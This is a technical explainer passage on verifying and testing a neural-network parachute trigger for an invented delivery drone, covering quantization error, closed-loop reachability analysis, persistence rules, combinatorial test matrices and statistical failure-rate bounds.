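Engineers can't scale up the result of a weak test on a network as they can on a bridgewire, because the network's score can fall faster at larger errors. Suppose an accelerometer error of 0.2 m/s² lowers the drone's score in a turn from 0.5 to 0.45. Multiplying that drop by four predicts a score of 0.3 at 0.8 m/s², and the parachute would not fire. But if the score falls by 2 per m/s² once the error exceeds 0.4 m/s², it drops from 0.4 at that point to −0.4 at 0.8 m/s², and the parachute fires.

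A proof that covers all errors up to 0.8 m/s² also covers all errors up to 0.4 m/s², because the larger set contains the smaller one. Passing a test at 0.8 m/s² gives no such assurance about smaller errors.

The two margins also measure different quantities. The drone's 8 dB margin in a hover is a ratio of two sensor errors, whereas the margin on the firing circuit can be read as a margin on the radio field. The accelerometer's error grows with the square of the field, so a field 1.58 times as strong would cause 2.5 times the error. The 8 dB margin in sensor error is therefore only a 4 dB margin in field strength, and raising the field from 20 V/m to 32 V/m would eliminate it.

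The team also cannot apply the 16.5 dB requirement for initiators to the network. That would require a certified radius of 5.3 m/s². In a hover, an error that large could lower the accelerometer's reading from 9.8 to 4.5 m/s², which is what the sensor would correctly measure if the drone lost more than half of its lift. A network that ignored such a reading might miss a real emergency. This conflict does not arise for the initiator, because its firing current of 5 A is far above any interference the team would accept. The team has to derive the decision margin from the drone's physics and the uncertainty in its disturbance set.

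### When the drone runs a different network from the one verified

Verifiers typically treat a network as a formula computed with exact numbers, but the drone's processor rounds every result, so the order of the additions can change the outcome. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A compiler that rearranges a sum to make it faster can therefore change g.

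*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. It shows that modifying a network's weights or structure can make CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network is mathematically different from the verified one. Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would miss behaviour that depends on the order in which a particular processor adds numbers.

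Both works are mainly about attackers who deliberately exploit these differences. Accidental rounding in 32-bit arithmetic usually matters only if g is extremely close to 0. Such cases arose in the competition, where Ladner and colleagues did not penalise counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not let them overturn another tool's proof either. The drone's team can avoid most of these disputes by proving that g stays above 0.01 rather than just above 0.

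Quantization causes much larger differences. Small processors often store a network's numbers as integers, such as those from −127 to 127, to save memory and time. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which divides each value by a scale factor s, rounds the result, and clamps anything outside the range to the nearest limit. Multiplying the resulting integer by s gives an approximation of the original value.

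Suppose the drone's compiler converts the accelerometer readings, which range from −157 to 157 m/s², to 8-bit integers. The scale factor is 157/127, or 1.24 m/s², so rounding can change a reading by up to 0.62 m/s², nearly as much as the error from the data mast. In a hover, this leaves 1.38 m/s² of the 2 m/s² certified radius and reduces the margin from 8 to 4.7 dB. With 16-bit integers for the inputs, the rounding error would be only about 0.002 m/s².

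Rounding the weights and intermediate results also changes the score. If the team can prove that the deployed score never differs from the verified one by more than Δ, they can subtract Δ from g before calculating the radius. With Δ = 0.2, the margin falls by 0.4 dB to 7.5 dB in a hover, and by 4.4 dB to −14.5 dB in the hard turn, where g falls from 0.5 to 0.3. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) likewise identifies inputs near decision boundaries as those where quantization is most likely to void a guarantee.

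Comparing the two versions on test inputs is not enough to establish Δ. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a check that runs the integer version and a floating-point reference on a fixed input, records the largest difference, and repeats the integer run to confirm that it gives the same result. This check is good for catching a faulty conversion, but the difference may be larger on another input.

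The most direct solution is to verify the integer network itself. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) argues that verification has to account for the finite arithmetic of real computers. Integers make this easier in one respect, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result as long as no sum exceeds the available range. The verifier still has to model rounding and clamping exactly as the drone's processor performs them, and the team has to confirm that the compiled program rounds and clamps the same way.

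## Following noise through the control loop over time

A proof about a single decision takes the drone's state as given. It can show that no radio message in the disturbance set will fire the parachute while the drone hovers. But sensor errors also affect how the drone flies, so after a few seconds of wrong readings it may no longer be hovering.

### Why safe decisions do not add up to a safe flight

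Suppose the invented drone has a second network that controls its height. This network estimates how fast the drone is sinking by adding up accelerometer readings over time. A message from the data mast shifts those readings by up to 0.8 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, so it can shift the estimated speed by up to 0.08 m/s, which is harmless.

However, the shift stays in the estimate after the message ends, and rectification usually pushes the readings in the same direction. The mast can send 25 messages in under half a minute. By then the drone could be sinking at 2 m/s while its estimate showed level flight.

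The unintended descent matters for the parachute because g falls as the drone sinks. One message can lower g by at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is safe in a hover, where g is 4. But if the descent has already lowered g to 1.5, the next message can fire the parachute. The proof for the hover is still correct, but it doesn't cover the state the drone is now in.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) makes the same point about control software in general. Decisions that each look harmless can add up to a failure that appears only after a delay, so an engineer has to examine sequences of decisions. If a controller chooses between k options at each step, there are k^H sequences of H decisions. A height controller that chooses only between "climb" and "sink" 100 times a second has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences in one second.

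### The closed loop as one system

To avoid checking sequences one by one, engineers combine the drone, its sensors and its controller into a single formula:

next x = f(x, π(x + e))

Here x is the drone's state, such as its height and speed, and e is the error in what the controller receives. The controller π turns the corrupted state into a command, and the physics f turns the old state and the command into the next state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes the loop this way and adds an input for disturbances such as wind. Once the network's weights are fixed, only the errors and disturbances can vary, and the analysis assumes the worst case for both.

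The reachable set contains every state the drone can reach from its starting states under the errors in the disturbance set. The drone passes if g is above 1.6 in every state in this set, because a message cannot bring g to 0 from such a state.

### One computation, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. The drone starts with a sink speed s between −1 and 1 m/s, where a negative value means that it is climbing. Between messages, the barometer corrects a fifth of the error in the estimated speed, so the error levels off at 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 m/s instead of growing without limit. Every half second, the height network commands a change of speed. The team has used bound propagation to prove that this change is always within 0.1 m/s of −0.5 times the estimated speed. The loop is then

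new s = s − 0.5 × (s + e) + r

where e is between −0.4 and 0.4, and r, the network's deviation from the simple rule, is between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that g stays above 1.6 as long as the drone sinks at less than 4 m/s.

At each step, the team first bounds the command for every state in the current set, then uses the physics to compute the next set. With plain intervals, a speed of up to 1 m/s in either direction gives an estimated speed of up to 1.4 m/s and a command of up to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 m/s. Adding the command to the speed gives a new range of up to 1.8 m/s. After two more steps, the range reaches 4.8 m/s, and the analysis reports that the drone may be unsafe.

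This is a false alarm. The calculation added the fastest descent to a command that would make the drone sink even faster, but the network gives that command only when the estimate shows a climb. Collecting the terms in s before inserting the ranges keeps this connection:

new s = 0.5 × s − 0.5 × e + r

The largest speed after one step is now 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 m/s.

| Time | Largest speed, plain intervals | Largest speed, keeping the connection |
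|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 4.8 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 7.5 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

The better calculation also covers the rest of the flight. After one step, every possible speed lies within the starting range, so the same argument applies to each later step, and the speed never exceeds 1 m/s. Such proofs are harder to find for realistic systems, and the tools described below analyze the system only up to a fixed time horizon.

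### Why the computed set grows

In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) call the cause of this false alarm the dependency problem, which also loosened the interval bounds on the two-neuron network.

The shape of the set causes a separate error called the wrapping effect. If x and y are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, the possible pairs form a diagonal line, but the smallest box around them is a full square. On the drone, a box for height and speed would include a drone that has been sinking fast for two seconds without losing any height. The next step starts from the whole box, including these impossible states. If a square turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing, and the analysis draws a new upright box around the previous one after each turn, the box becomes √2 times as wide per step and is 32 times too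 wide after ten steps.

Lin and colleagues measured this growth on a simulated rover. They compared their method with NNV, a tool that represented the set by a box at each time step. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

The computed set of possible states can grow so large that the analysis becomes useless. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extended its analysis of a quadrotor to up to five times the usual horizon. In 42% of the cases, the computed set became infinitely large. In the others, its median volume at the longest horizon was 18.6 times that of a set estimated by sampling.

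An over-approximation contains every state that the drone can reach, so checking it never misses a failure, but it can fail to prove that a safe drone is safe. The usual remedy is again splitting, this time of the starting states. For the quadrotor, splitting reduced the infinite cases to 24% and the median ratio to 6.2. In a shorter test, splitting into eight parts cut the volume by 70% and increased the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

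### Working forwards, backwards or on a grid

The drone example used forward analysis, which starts from the allowed states and follows them through time. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and looks for earlier states that lead to them. Sensor errors can determine whether a state leads to an unsafe one, so *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a target under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance.

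The drone team can use both sets. To rule out false actuation, it has to show that no state in ordinary flight is in the "may" set, the states from which some error could lead to firing. To rule out missed actuation, it has to show that every state in a real fall is in the "must" set, the states that lead to firing whatever the errors. If the team approximates these sets, its "may" set can include extra states but can't omit any, while its "must" set can omit states but can't include extra ones.

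Backward analysis is harder because a network calculates commands from states, and many different states can produce the same command. Akinwande and colleagues therefore run most of the steps forwards and the last few backwards, then check that the two resulting sets of states do not overlap. They compared this with a purely forward analysis on three simulated systems. For proofs that a system avoids unsafe states, the combined method was up to seven times as fast on a car with four state variables, cutting the time from 2,928 to 409 seconds. It was about 1.7 times as fast on an aircraft with six state variables, but took about three times as long on an easy problem, a moving cart.

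In this method, disturbances act on the system's motion, but the controller receives the true state, so the drone's team would have to add the sensor errors before using it.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis gives every state a value V, the lowest safety score that the worst errors can force from there. For the drone, the safety score is g − 1.6. The calculation starts at the end of the time horizon and works back:

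V(x, now) = the smaller of score(x) and the lowest V(next x, one step later) over all allowed errors

If V is above 0 at a state, no sequence of errors within the horizon leads from that state to an unsafe one. A computer stores V on a grid, which can represent an unsafe region of any shape and so avoids the wrapping effect. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, three variables need a million points, and the 12 variables that describe a quadrotor's motion would need 10^24. V is also approximate between grid points, so the team should not rely on a value barely above 0.

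### What researchers have analysed

Lin and colleagues used the grid method on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula uses these estimates to steer. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and proved the aircraft safe for error bounds that cover 99.68% of those errors. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but it passed with other values of its two steering parameters.

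A coverage of 99.68% leaves out about one image in 300. If the errors were independent, a controller that reads its sensor 100 times a second would receive an error outside the bounds about every three seconds. One such error may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs.

Their other case was a rover that drives across the Moon in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 m every second until it switches on its lights. A network steered the rover, so the team first had to bound the network's commands with α,β-CROWN, which took about 30 minutes. The grid calculation then took 20 seconds. The team also calculated how long the rover can safely leave its lights off from each state, and a runtime monitor could enforce that limit.

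Evans and Armellin replace boxes with polynomials, which can describe curved sets and keep the connections between variables. They split the starting region wherever the polynomial becomes too inaccurate. In their first case, a network with four inputs steers a spacecraft to a target from a starting position that may be off by up to 55 m in one direction and 150 m in the other. The method divided this region into 35 parts and assessed 30 of them, covering 92.2% of the region, as safe. In the second case, a flight from Earth to Mars with seven state variables, it produced 478 parts. Even a tiny starting error in certain directions moved the spacecraft into a part where its arrival speed might be too high.

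ESA's *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) describes the aim of this approach as a validated safety certificate. The published method falls somewhat short of that because Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomials' remaining error by fitting a curve to their coefficients and extending it by one term. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove a limit on the error. The analysis also covers only errors in the starting position, so a drone that receives new sensor errors throughout its flight needs a method that adds them at every step.

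Methods that do not use a grid can handle more state variables. Shen and Chou analysed six connected quadrotors with 72 state variables over two seconds of flight. The calculation took 0.2 seconds and gave position ranges that were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by sampling 100,000 flights.

Cameras are harder because a small colour image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 inputs. These pixels do not vary independently. In a picture of a swinging pendulum, for example, the angle determines where every part of the pendulum appears. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore bounds each pixel as a function of such angles and positions, then passes the bounds through the network and the physics. For three standard simulated tasks, this method produced useful reachable sets several time steps ahead.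 Bounding one 100 × 100 image took between 4 and 26 seconds. The sets became looser over time, and they were also looser with larger images, especially for a two-armed pendulum.

Their method covers uncertainty about where objects are, but not the missing rows and coloured bands that electromagnetic interference causes in real camera images. It also assumes that someone can divide the scene into separate objects and model how each one moves. That assumption is realistic in a simulator, but much less so above a city.

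### Searching for a failing flight

If the reachable set includes an unsafe state, the team has to find out whether the system can actually reach it. Falsification simulates flights and searches for errors that make one fail. It can adjust the errors to lower g, as α,β-CROWN does when it looks for a counterexample, but it does so over a whole flight instead of one decision. If g reaches 0, the team has a sequence of errors that it can replay and correct for.

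The search is faster when reachability analysis has already ruled out the safe regions. Tsujio and colleagues group sequences of decisions, discard every group that their analysis proves safe, and search the rest. On models of a water tank and a car engine, this reduced the time to find failures by up to 98%. Both systems had ordinary control code, so the result does not show how much time the method would save with a learned controller.

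A search that finds nothing does not prove that the drone is safe. ESA points out that even a very large number of random simulations leaves the inputs between the tested points unchecked. Lin and colleagues simulated a conventional controller for their rover, with 10,000 runs of random errors from each grid point, and still missed many starting states from which the worst errors caused a collision. The estimates had stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would probably not have revealed them. On the drone, random errors would rarely push all ten readings of a message in the same direction, whereas rectification usually does.

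Random simulations support a statistical claim about the failure rate, just as firing tests do for initiators, but only for the error distribution used in the simulations. A guided search does not support such a claim, because its simulated flights are not a random sample. The team can still test the search by planting a known fault in a copy of the network and checking whether the search finds it.

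### Requiring the fire signal to persist

A simple way to reject brief errors is to fire only after several decisions in a row call for it. If each of the invented drone's decisions has a 0.001 chance of wrongly calling for the parachute, acting on single decisions would produce about 360 false calls an hour. If the drone instead requires five calls in a row and the errors are independent, the chance that five given decisions are all wrong is 0.001^5, or 10^-15, which amounts to about one false actuation in 300,000 years of flight.

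This figure does not hold if the errors come in bursts. Suppose a 100-millisecond message raises the chance of a wrong decision to 0.9 for ten decisions in a row. The chance that the first five all call for firing is 0.9^5, or 0.59, and the chance of five in a row anywhere in the message is 0.89. Both figures assume that the ten decisions are independent once the message has begun, but a constant offset that affects them all equally may make them all wrong together.

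The rule must therefore require more consecutive decisions than the disturbance can affect. The drone's network uses the last ten readings for each decision, so if a message corrupts ten readings, the final corrupted one stays in the input for nine more decisions. One message can therefore affect 19 decisions in a row. Requiring eleven decisions is too few, but requiring 20 ensures that at least one is based entirely on clean readings.

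This also helps with the hard turn, for which the team had no proof. Even if a message brings g to 0 in all 19 decisions, the parachute stays packed as long as the clean decision gives a g above 0. The team then has to prove that it does so in the state the drone is in after the message, which requires analyzing the closed loop. The counter becomes a state variable, and the unsafe states are those in which it reaches 20. The software also has to reset the counter after every decision against firing. Otherwise the counter could accumulate the effects of separate messages, much as Mars Polar Lander's software stored a false touchdown signal.

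The price is a delay in a real fall:

| Decisions required in a row | Added delay | Extra fall, starting from rest | Extra fall, if already falling at 10 m/s | Can one message fire the parachute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 ms | 0.01 m | 0.4 m | Yes |
| 20 | 190 ms | 0.18 m | 2.1 m | No, if the clean decision is correct |
| 100 | 990 ms | 4.8 m | 14.7 m | No, if the clean decision is correct |

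The table assumes that the network recognises a real fall in every decision. A single miss resets the counter, so if the network recognises the fall in only 90% of decisions, independently, the drone needs 72 decisions on average to get 20 detections in a row, a delay of about 0.7 seconds. Requiring detections in 20 of the last 25 decisions instead would tolerate five misses and still reject a single message, which can affect only 19 decisions.

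None of these rules helps against a frozen sensor or a bias that lasts for minutes. The choice of 20 also depends on the length of the mast's messages. If the mast's operator doubled that length, each message could affect 29 decisions, and 20 would be too few.

### A learned trigger in fusion experiments

Fusion researchers have tried learned triggers on tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold an extremely hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma in a magnetic field. Sometimes the plasma escapes this control within milliseconds, a disruption that can damage the machine's walls. Operators can limit the damage by injecting gas that makes the plasma radiate its energy away, but the injection cannot be undone and ends the experiment.

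JET, a large tokamak in Britain, ran a predictor called APODIS on its real-time data network. Its alarm rule resembles a persistence rule, except that its designers trained it on data. Three classifiers each score one of three consecutive 32-millisecond windows, and a fourth combines the scores into a decision. *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-like Wall Campaigns* (Vega, Dormido-Canto and colleagues, 2013) reports that APODIS missed 1.64% of disruptions and raised false alarms in 0.92% of experiments without a disruption. Its alarms came an average of 426 milliseconds before the disruption.

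In dedicated experiments on EAST, a tokamak in China, a learned predictor triggered the injection itself. It raised an alarm when its estimate of the disruption risk passed a preset threshold, and the alarm released neon gas into the plasma. Hu, Rea and colleagues (2021) found from recorded data in *Real-Time Prediction of High-Density EAST Disruptions Using Random Forest* that the best threshold would catch 92% of disruptions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.9%.

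Such rates may be acceptable where a false alarm means losing one experiment. For a delivery service that makes 1,000 flights a day, JET's false-alarm rate would mean about nine unnecessary parachute firings a day. An average warning time of 426 milliseconds also doesn't rule out late alarms. If the gas needs 10 milliseconds to reach the plasma, an alarm 5 milliseconds before the disruption is as useless as a missed one.

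## Testing every configuration, and what the tests prove

The radio-field test and the proofs so far each cover one version of the drone. A delivery company flies hundreds of drones that differ in sensors, cables and software, and each drone spends some of its time in a crate or on a workbench. A configuration is one combination of hardware, wiring, software, network weights and operating phase. A result for one configuration applies to another only if someone can explain why the difference is harmless.

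### From storage to launch

The military has the most developed practice for this. According to the Department of Defense, an initiator's response depends on the radio environment, the physical configuration of the ordnance and the way people handle it. Testers therefore expose ordnance in six phases, and carry out the normal procedures for each phase while the transmitter is on. The phases translate to the invented drone roughly as follows:

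| Ordnance phase | The drone in that phase | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | In a crate, with its battery out | Unknown transmitters near the road or depot |
| Assembly and disassembly | A technician plugs in the initiator | Exposed leads |
| Staged | Complete and waiting at the depot | No crate around it |
| Loading and unloading | Someone fits the battery and the parcel | Hands, tools and handheld radios close by |
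| Loaded on the platform | Armed on the launch pad | Power to the driver |
| Just after launch | Climbing at full throttle | Heavy motor currents near the leads |

The test field also changes with the phase. The Department of Defense uses lower levels for phases when people have to handle the ordnance, because they could not safely work in the strongest fields. With slow initiators, it tests unpowered firing circuits at the average field and powered ones at the peak. It notes that crews may power some firing circuits during loading to run diagnostics. If the drone checks its own driver while someone fits the parcel, the team has to test that phase at the peak field.

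*JOTP-011* (2014), a US military test procedure for weapon safety, calls for exposing the weapon together with the platform that carries it. *DA PAM 385–64* (2023), the Department of the Army's manual on explosives safety, explains that an item's susceptibility can vary with the platform. A parachute unit that passed on one drone model would therefore need another test on the next model.

The surroundings include anything people bring with them. According to In Compliance, the 2020 revision of the military standard extends the requirement for compatibility within a system to temporary and portable electronics. For a delivery drone, that could include a switched-on phone that a customer is returning in the parcel.

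### Why an untested state counts as unsafe

The military sorts ordnance into three classes. "Safe" ordnance has enough shielding or other protection that the standard's radio environment does not affect any of its initiators. "Susceptible" ordnance has a problem that a test or analysis has confirmed. "Unsafe" ordnance is mostly ordnance whose classification is unknown, because the Department of the Army puts every such item in this class until someone establishes its status.

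An item that tested safe when closed becomes unsafe when someone opens it, damages it or attaches test leads for a resistance check. Exposing the wiring removes its shield and may lengthen the antenna it forms. Suppose the drone's team fixed the resonance at 300 MHz with a filter on the driver board. When a technician unplugs the initiator, the filter no longer protects its leads, so the measured margin no longer applies.

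The Army's remedy is to put the item in a sealed, all-metal container, or to work on it only where the radio field is known to be weak. It warns that cardboard, wood, plastic and metal pallets give no protection. A spare parachute unit that arrives in a cardboard box would therefore have only its built-in protection.

A small change can void a classification too. The Department of Defense describes a life vest with a bridgewire initiator and a battery pack that salt water activates. The Navy certified the vest against radio hazards and fielded it. Engineers then changed the type of battery, which on paper affected only the power supply, and nobody submitted the change for a new radio assessment. Vests began to inflate on their own on flight decks and in the air. Investigators found that the new pack had made the firing circuit resonate with a ship's radar.

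### A test matrix for the drone

A learned controller adds more ways for two machines to differ. The drone fleet may run two releases of the weights during an update, and the compiler may store numbers with 8 or 16 bits. The processor, the accelerometer's production batch, the cable route, the firmware and the operating mode can also vary. With three options each for the batch and the mode, and two for each of the other five factors, the invented fleet has 2^5 × 3 × 3 = 288 configurations, not counting differences in storage and handling.

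Covering arrays make such a list manageable. A pairwise array is a set of tests in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute, covers all pairs among 72 combinations of computer hardware and software with ten tests. The drone needs nine:

| Test | Mode | Sensor batch | Weights | Precision | Processor | Cable route | Firmware |
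|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hover | 1 | New | 16-bit | A | Left | 2.0 |
| 2 | Hover | 2 | New | 8-bit | A | Right | 2.1 |
| 3 | Hover | 3 | Old | 8-bit | B | Right | 2.0 |
| 4 | Hard turn | 1 | Old | 8-bit | A | Right | 2.0 |
| 5 | Hard turn | 2 | Old | 16-bit | B | Left | 2.1 |
| 6 | Hard turn | 3 | New | 16-bit | A | Left | 2.1 |
| 7 | Descent | 1 | New | 8-bit | B | Left | 2.1 |
| 8 | Descent | 2 | Old | 16-bit | B | Right | 2.0 |
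| 9 | Descent | 3 | Old | 8-bit | A | Left | 2.0 |

The table includes the new weights in a hard turn (test 6), the new weights with 8-bit numbers (tests 2 and 7), and 8-bit numbers in a hard turn (test 4), but never all three together. Suppose that in a hard turn, where g starts at 0.5, a radio message, 8-bit rounding and the new weights each lower g by 0.2. With the message and either the rounding or the new weights, g falls to 0.1. With the message and both, g falls to −0.1 and the parachute fires. All nine tests could pass even if the fleet had this fault.

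The seven factors have 410 possible combinations of three values. Each test covers 35 of them, so nine tests cover at most 315 and leave almost a quarter untested. A three-way array would cover every one, but it would need at least 18 tests and could still miss four-way combinations.

### Whether a few factors are enough

The case for small arrays is empirical. NIST examined failures in several kinds of software and found that a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures in a NASA database application. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. No failure in any of the applications needed a combination of more than six values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they cannot guarantee to find every defect.

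Those figures come from ordinary software, where faulty code often runs only when explicit conditions are met. NIST's example is code that fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A network has no such branches and adds up all of its inputs in every decision, so there is less reason to expect that only two or three factors will matter.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise arrays miss in learned models. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using degraded photographs and mistyped questions. Each question went through 40 tests that disturbed either the photograph or the text, and 400 that disturbed both. For Alibaba's two Qwen models, 26 to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single tests failed at least one combined test. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average score would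 have looked excellent.

Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest combinations first, with the same number of tests, found 65 to 68%. Of the questions that passed at maximum strength, 11 to 14% failed at other settings, usually with at least one disturbance weaker. The model tested describes photographs, so these percentages do not transfer to the drone's parachute trigger, but they make it hard to assume that NIST's pattern holds for networks.

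Another approach is to predict the missing results. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) trained a second model on tests with one or two disturbances and used it to estimate accuracy under three or four. On five classification tasks, the overall estimate was off by less than 7% and required 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. Such estimates are useful for choosing where to test next, but they are far too coarse to support a claim that the parachute fires in fewer than 0.1% of trials.

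The drone's team can do better by using what it knows about the machine. The weights, precision and mode determine how the score responds to an error, and a computer can fully analyse all 12 of their combinations. The sensor batch and cable route mainly affect the size of the error, which technicians can measure separately. The team can then use a pairwise array to check for interactions that nobody thought of.

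### Injecting recorded noise into the real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real flight computer runs the real software while a simulator supplies its sensor readings. The simulator also receives the computer's commands, so a wrong reading changes the simulated flight as it would a real one. The test includes the effects of the processor, compiler and timing, which a proof about the network leaves out.

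The team already has recordings of the accelerometer on a stationary drone in the mast's field. Subtracting the true acceleration from these recordings leaves the error, which the simulator can add to its own readings in any manoeuvre. This works for offsets and bursts, but saturation, dropouts and frozen values depend on what the sensor would otherwise have measured, so the simulator has to produce them with rules.

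Technicians replace the initiator with a resistor that matches the bridgewire's resistance and record the current through it. The recorder has to register currents well below the no-fire level of 1 A as well as the full 5 A pulse. Otherwise it could miss a stray pulse close to the no-fire level.

The software should log g at every decision. Suppose the team injects 1,000 messages during hovers and 1,000 during hard turns, and the parachute never fires. A log of firings alone would make the two conditions look equally safe. The logged values of g might show that it never fell below 2.7 in a hover but reached 0.06 in a turn.

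The team can also check the proof against the log. They have proved that, in a hover, a message cannot lower g from 4 to less than 2.4. If the log contains a value of 2.2 during a hover, something is wrong even though nothing fired. The drone may be running different weights from the verified ones, or the error may have exceeded 0.8 m/s².

After the first runs, the team should search around the lowest score. It can start from the turn that gave 0.06 and vary the bank angle, the strength of the message and its start time within the computer's 10-millisecond cycle. A firing would quickly show that noise can trigger the action, but if nothing fires, the team cannot use the runs from this guided search to estimate a failure rate.

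This test leaves out the radio field itself. The simulator feeds in errors as numbers, so no current flows in the initiator leads and nothing disturbs the processor. Evidence about those two effects has to come from the earlier exposure with an inert initiator.

### What a clean run of tests supports

The calculation for the initiators works here too. If the parachute fires wrongly with probability p in each independent trial, n trials without a failure support a bound of p at 95% confidence when

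(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If each trial takes two seconds, the effort is:

| Claimed upper bound per trial | Trials without a failure | Time on one test rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 17 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 69 days |

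If one trial fails, the test no longer supports the claim at that sample size. The team would then have to find the cause or extend the test to about 4.7/p trials with no second failure, and it has to choose which rule to follow before testing starts.

A bound of 0.1% per trial can still allow frequent false actuations when there are many trials. If each trial is one radio message and each delivery flight passes the mast during 25 messages, a rate of 0.1% per message means a 2.5% chance of false actuation per flight. A service with 1,000 flights a day would falsely deploy parachutes on about 25 drones daily. At one in a million per message, it would have a false actuation about every 40 days.

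The trials also have to be independent. If the team has 30 recorded messages and replays each one 100 times in the same simulated hover, it has 3,000 clean runs but only 30 different tests. The network produces the same output for the same readings, so the repeats add almost no evidence. Thirty independent trials support a bound of only 9.5%.

An automated external defibrillator poses the same problem. It reads the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest, and a false actuation is a shock for a rhythm that does not need one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a learned classifier recommends no false shocks in 3,000 recordings with noise from chest compressions. If the recordings come from only 100 patients, many of the recordings will resemble each other. In the worst case they amount to 100 independent trials, which support a bound of about 3% on the false-shock rate.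 Missed actuations need a separate count on rhythms that do require a shock, because a device that never recommended a shock would pass the first test.

The bound is an average over the mix of conditions in the trials. If hard turns make up 1% of the drone's trials, 3,000 trials include about 30 of them. A network that fired the parachute in 5% of hard turns would still have a 22% chance of passing. The same problem arises when the team spreads 3,000 trials evenly over 12 configurations. Each configuration gets 250 trials, which support a bound of 1.2%, and the overall bound of 0.1% holds only for a fleet with the same even mix.

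### Making rare failures happen more often

Three million trials are a lot even for a simulator. Importance sampling reduces the number by choosing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then correcting for this in the calculation. If p(x) is the probability of a condition x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all trials in which the parachute fired

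Suppose one message in 10,000 near the drone's route is strong enough to be dangerous, and the team makes half of its 10,000 simulated messages strong. Each strong message then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of them fire the parachute, the estimated probability that a message fires it is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need a million trials, on average, to produce one failure.

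*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extended the idea to systems that make many decisions in a row. Its method adapts the disturbances to the system's current state. On four such systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling and earlier versions of importance sampling.

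The correction is valid only if the test can produce every kind of failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this condition formally, but a test can meet it and still give a wrong estimate. Suppose a weak message combined with a barometer fault also fires the parachute, and this combination occurs once in 100,000 messages in service but only once in 10 million in the team's test. The 10,000 trials will almost certainly miss it, and the team will report one in a million when the true rate is 11 times higher. If the combination does occur once in the trials, its weight of 100 will raise the estimate to about one in a hundred.

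*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, designed to show this weakness. Methods that learn where to sample can easily overlook the third region and then give a biased estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns language models, warns that this can happen even while the test is producing more failures than before, so a high failure count doesn't show that the estimate is sound. The drone's team could check the estimate by repeating it with a different sampling scheme, and by running ordinary trials on a version of the drone that fails more often.

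*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed accuracy for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in p(x). If strong messages are ten times as common as the team assumed, the true rate in the example is ten times the estimate.

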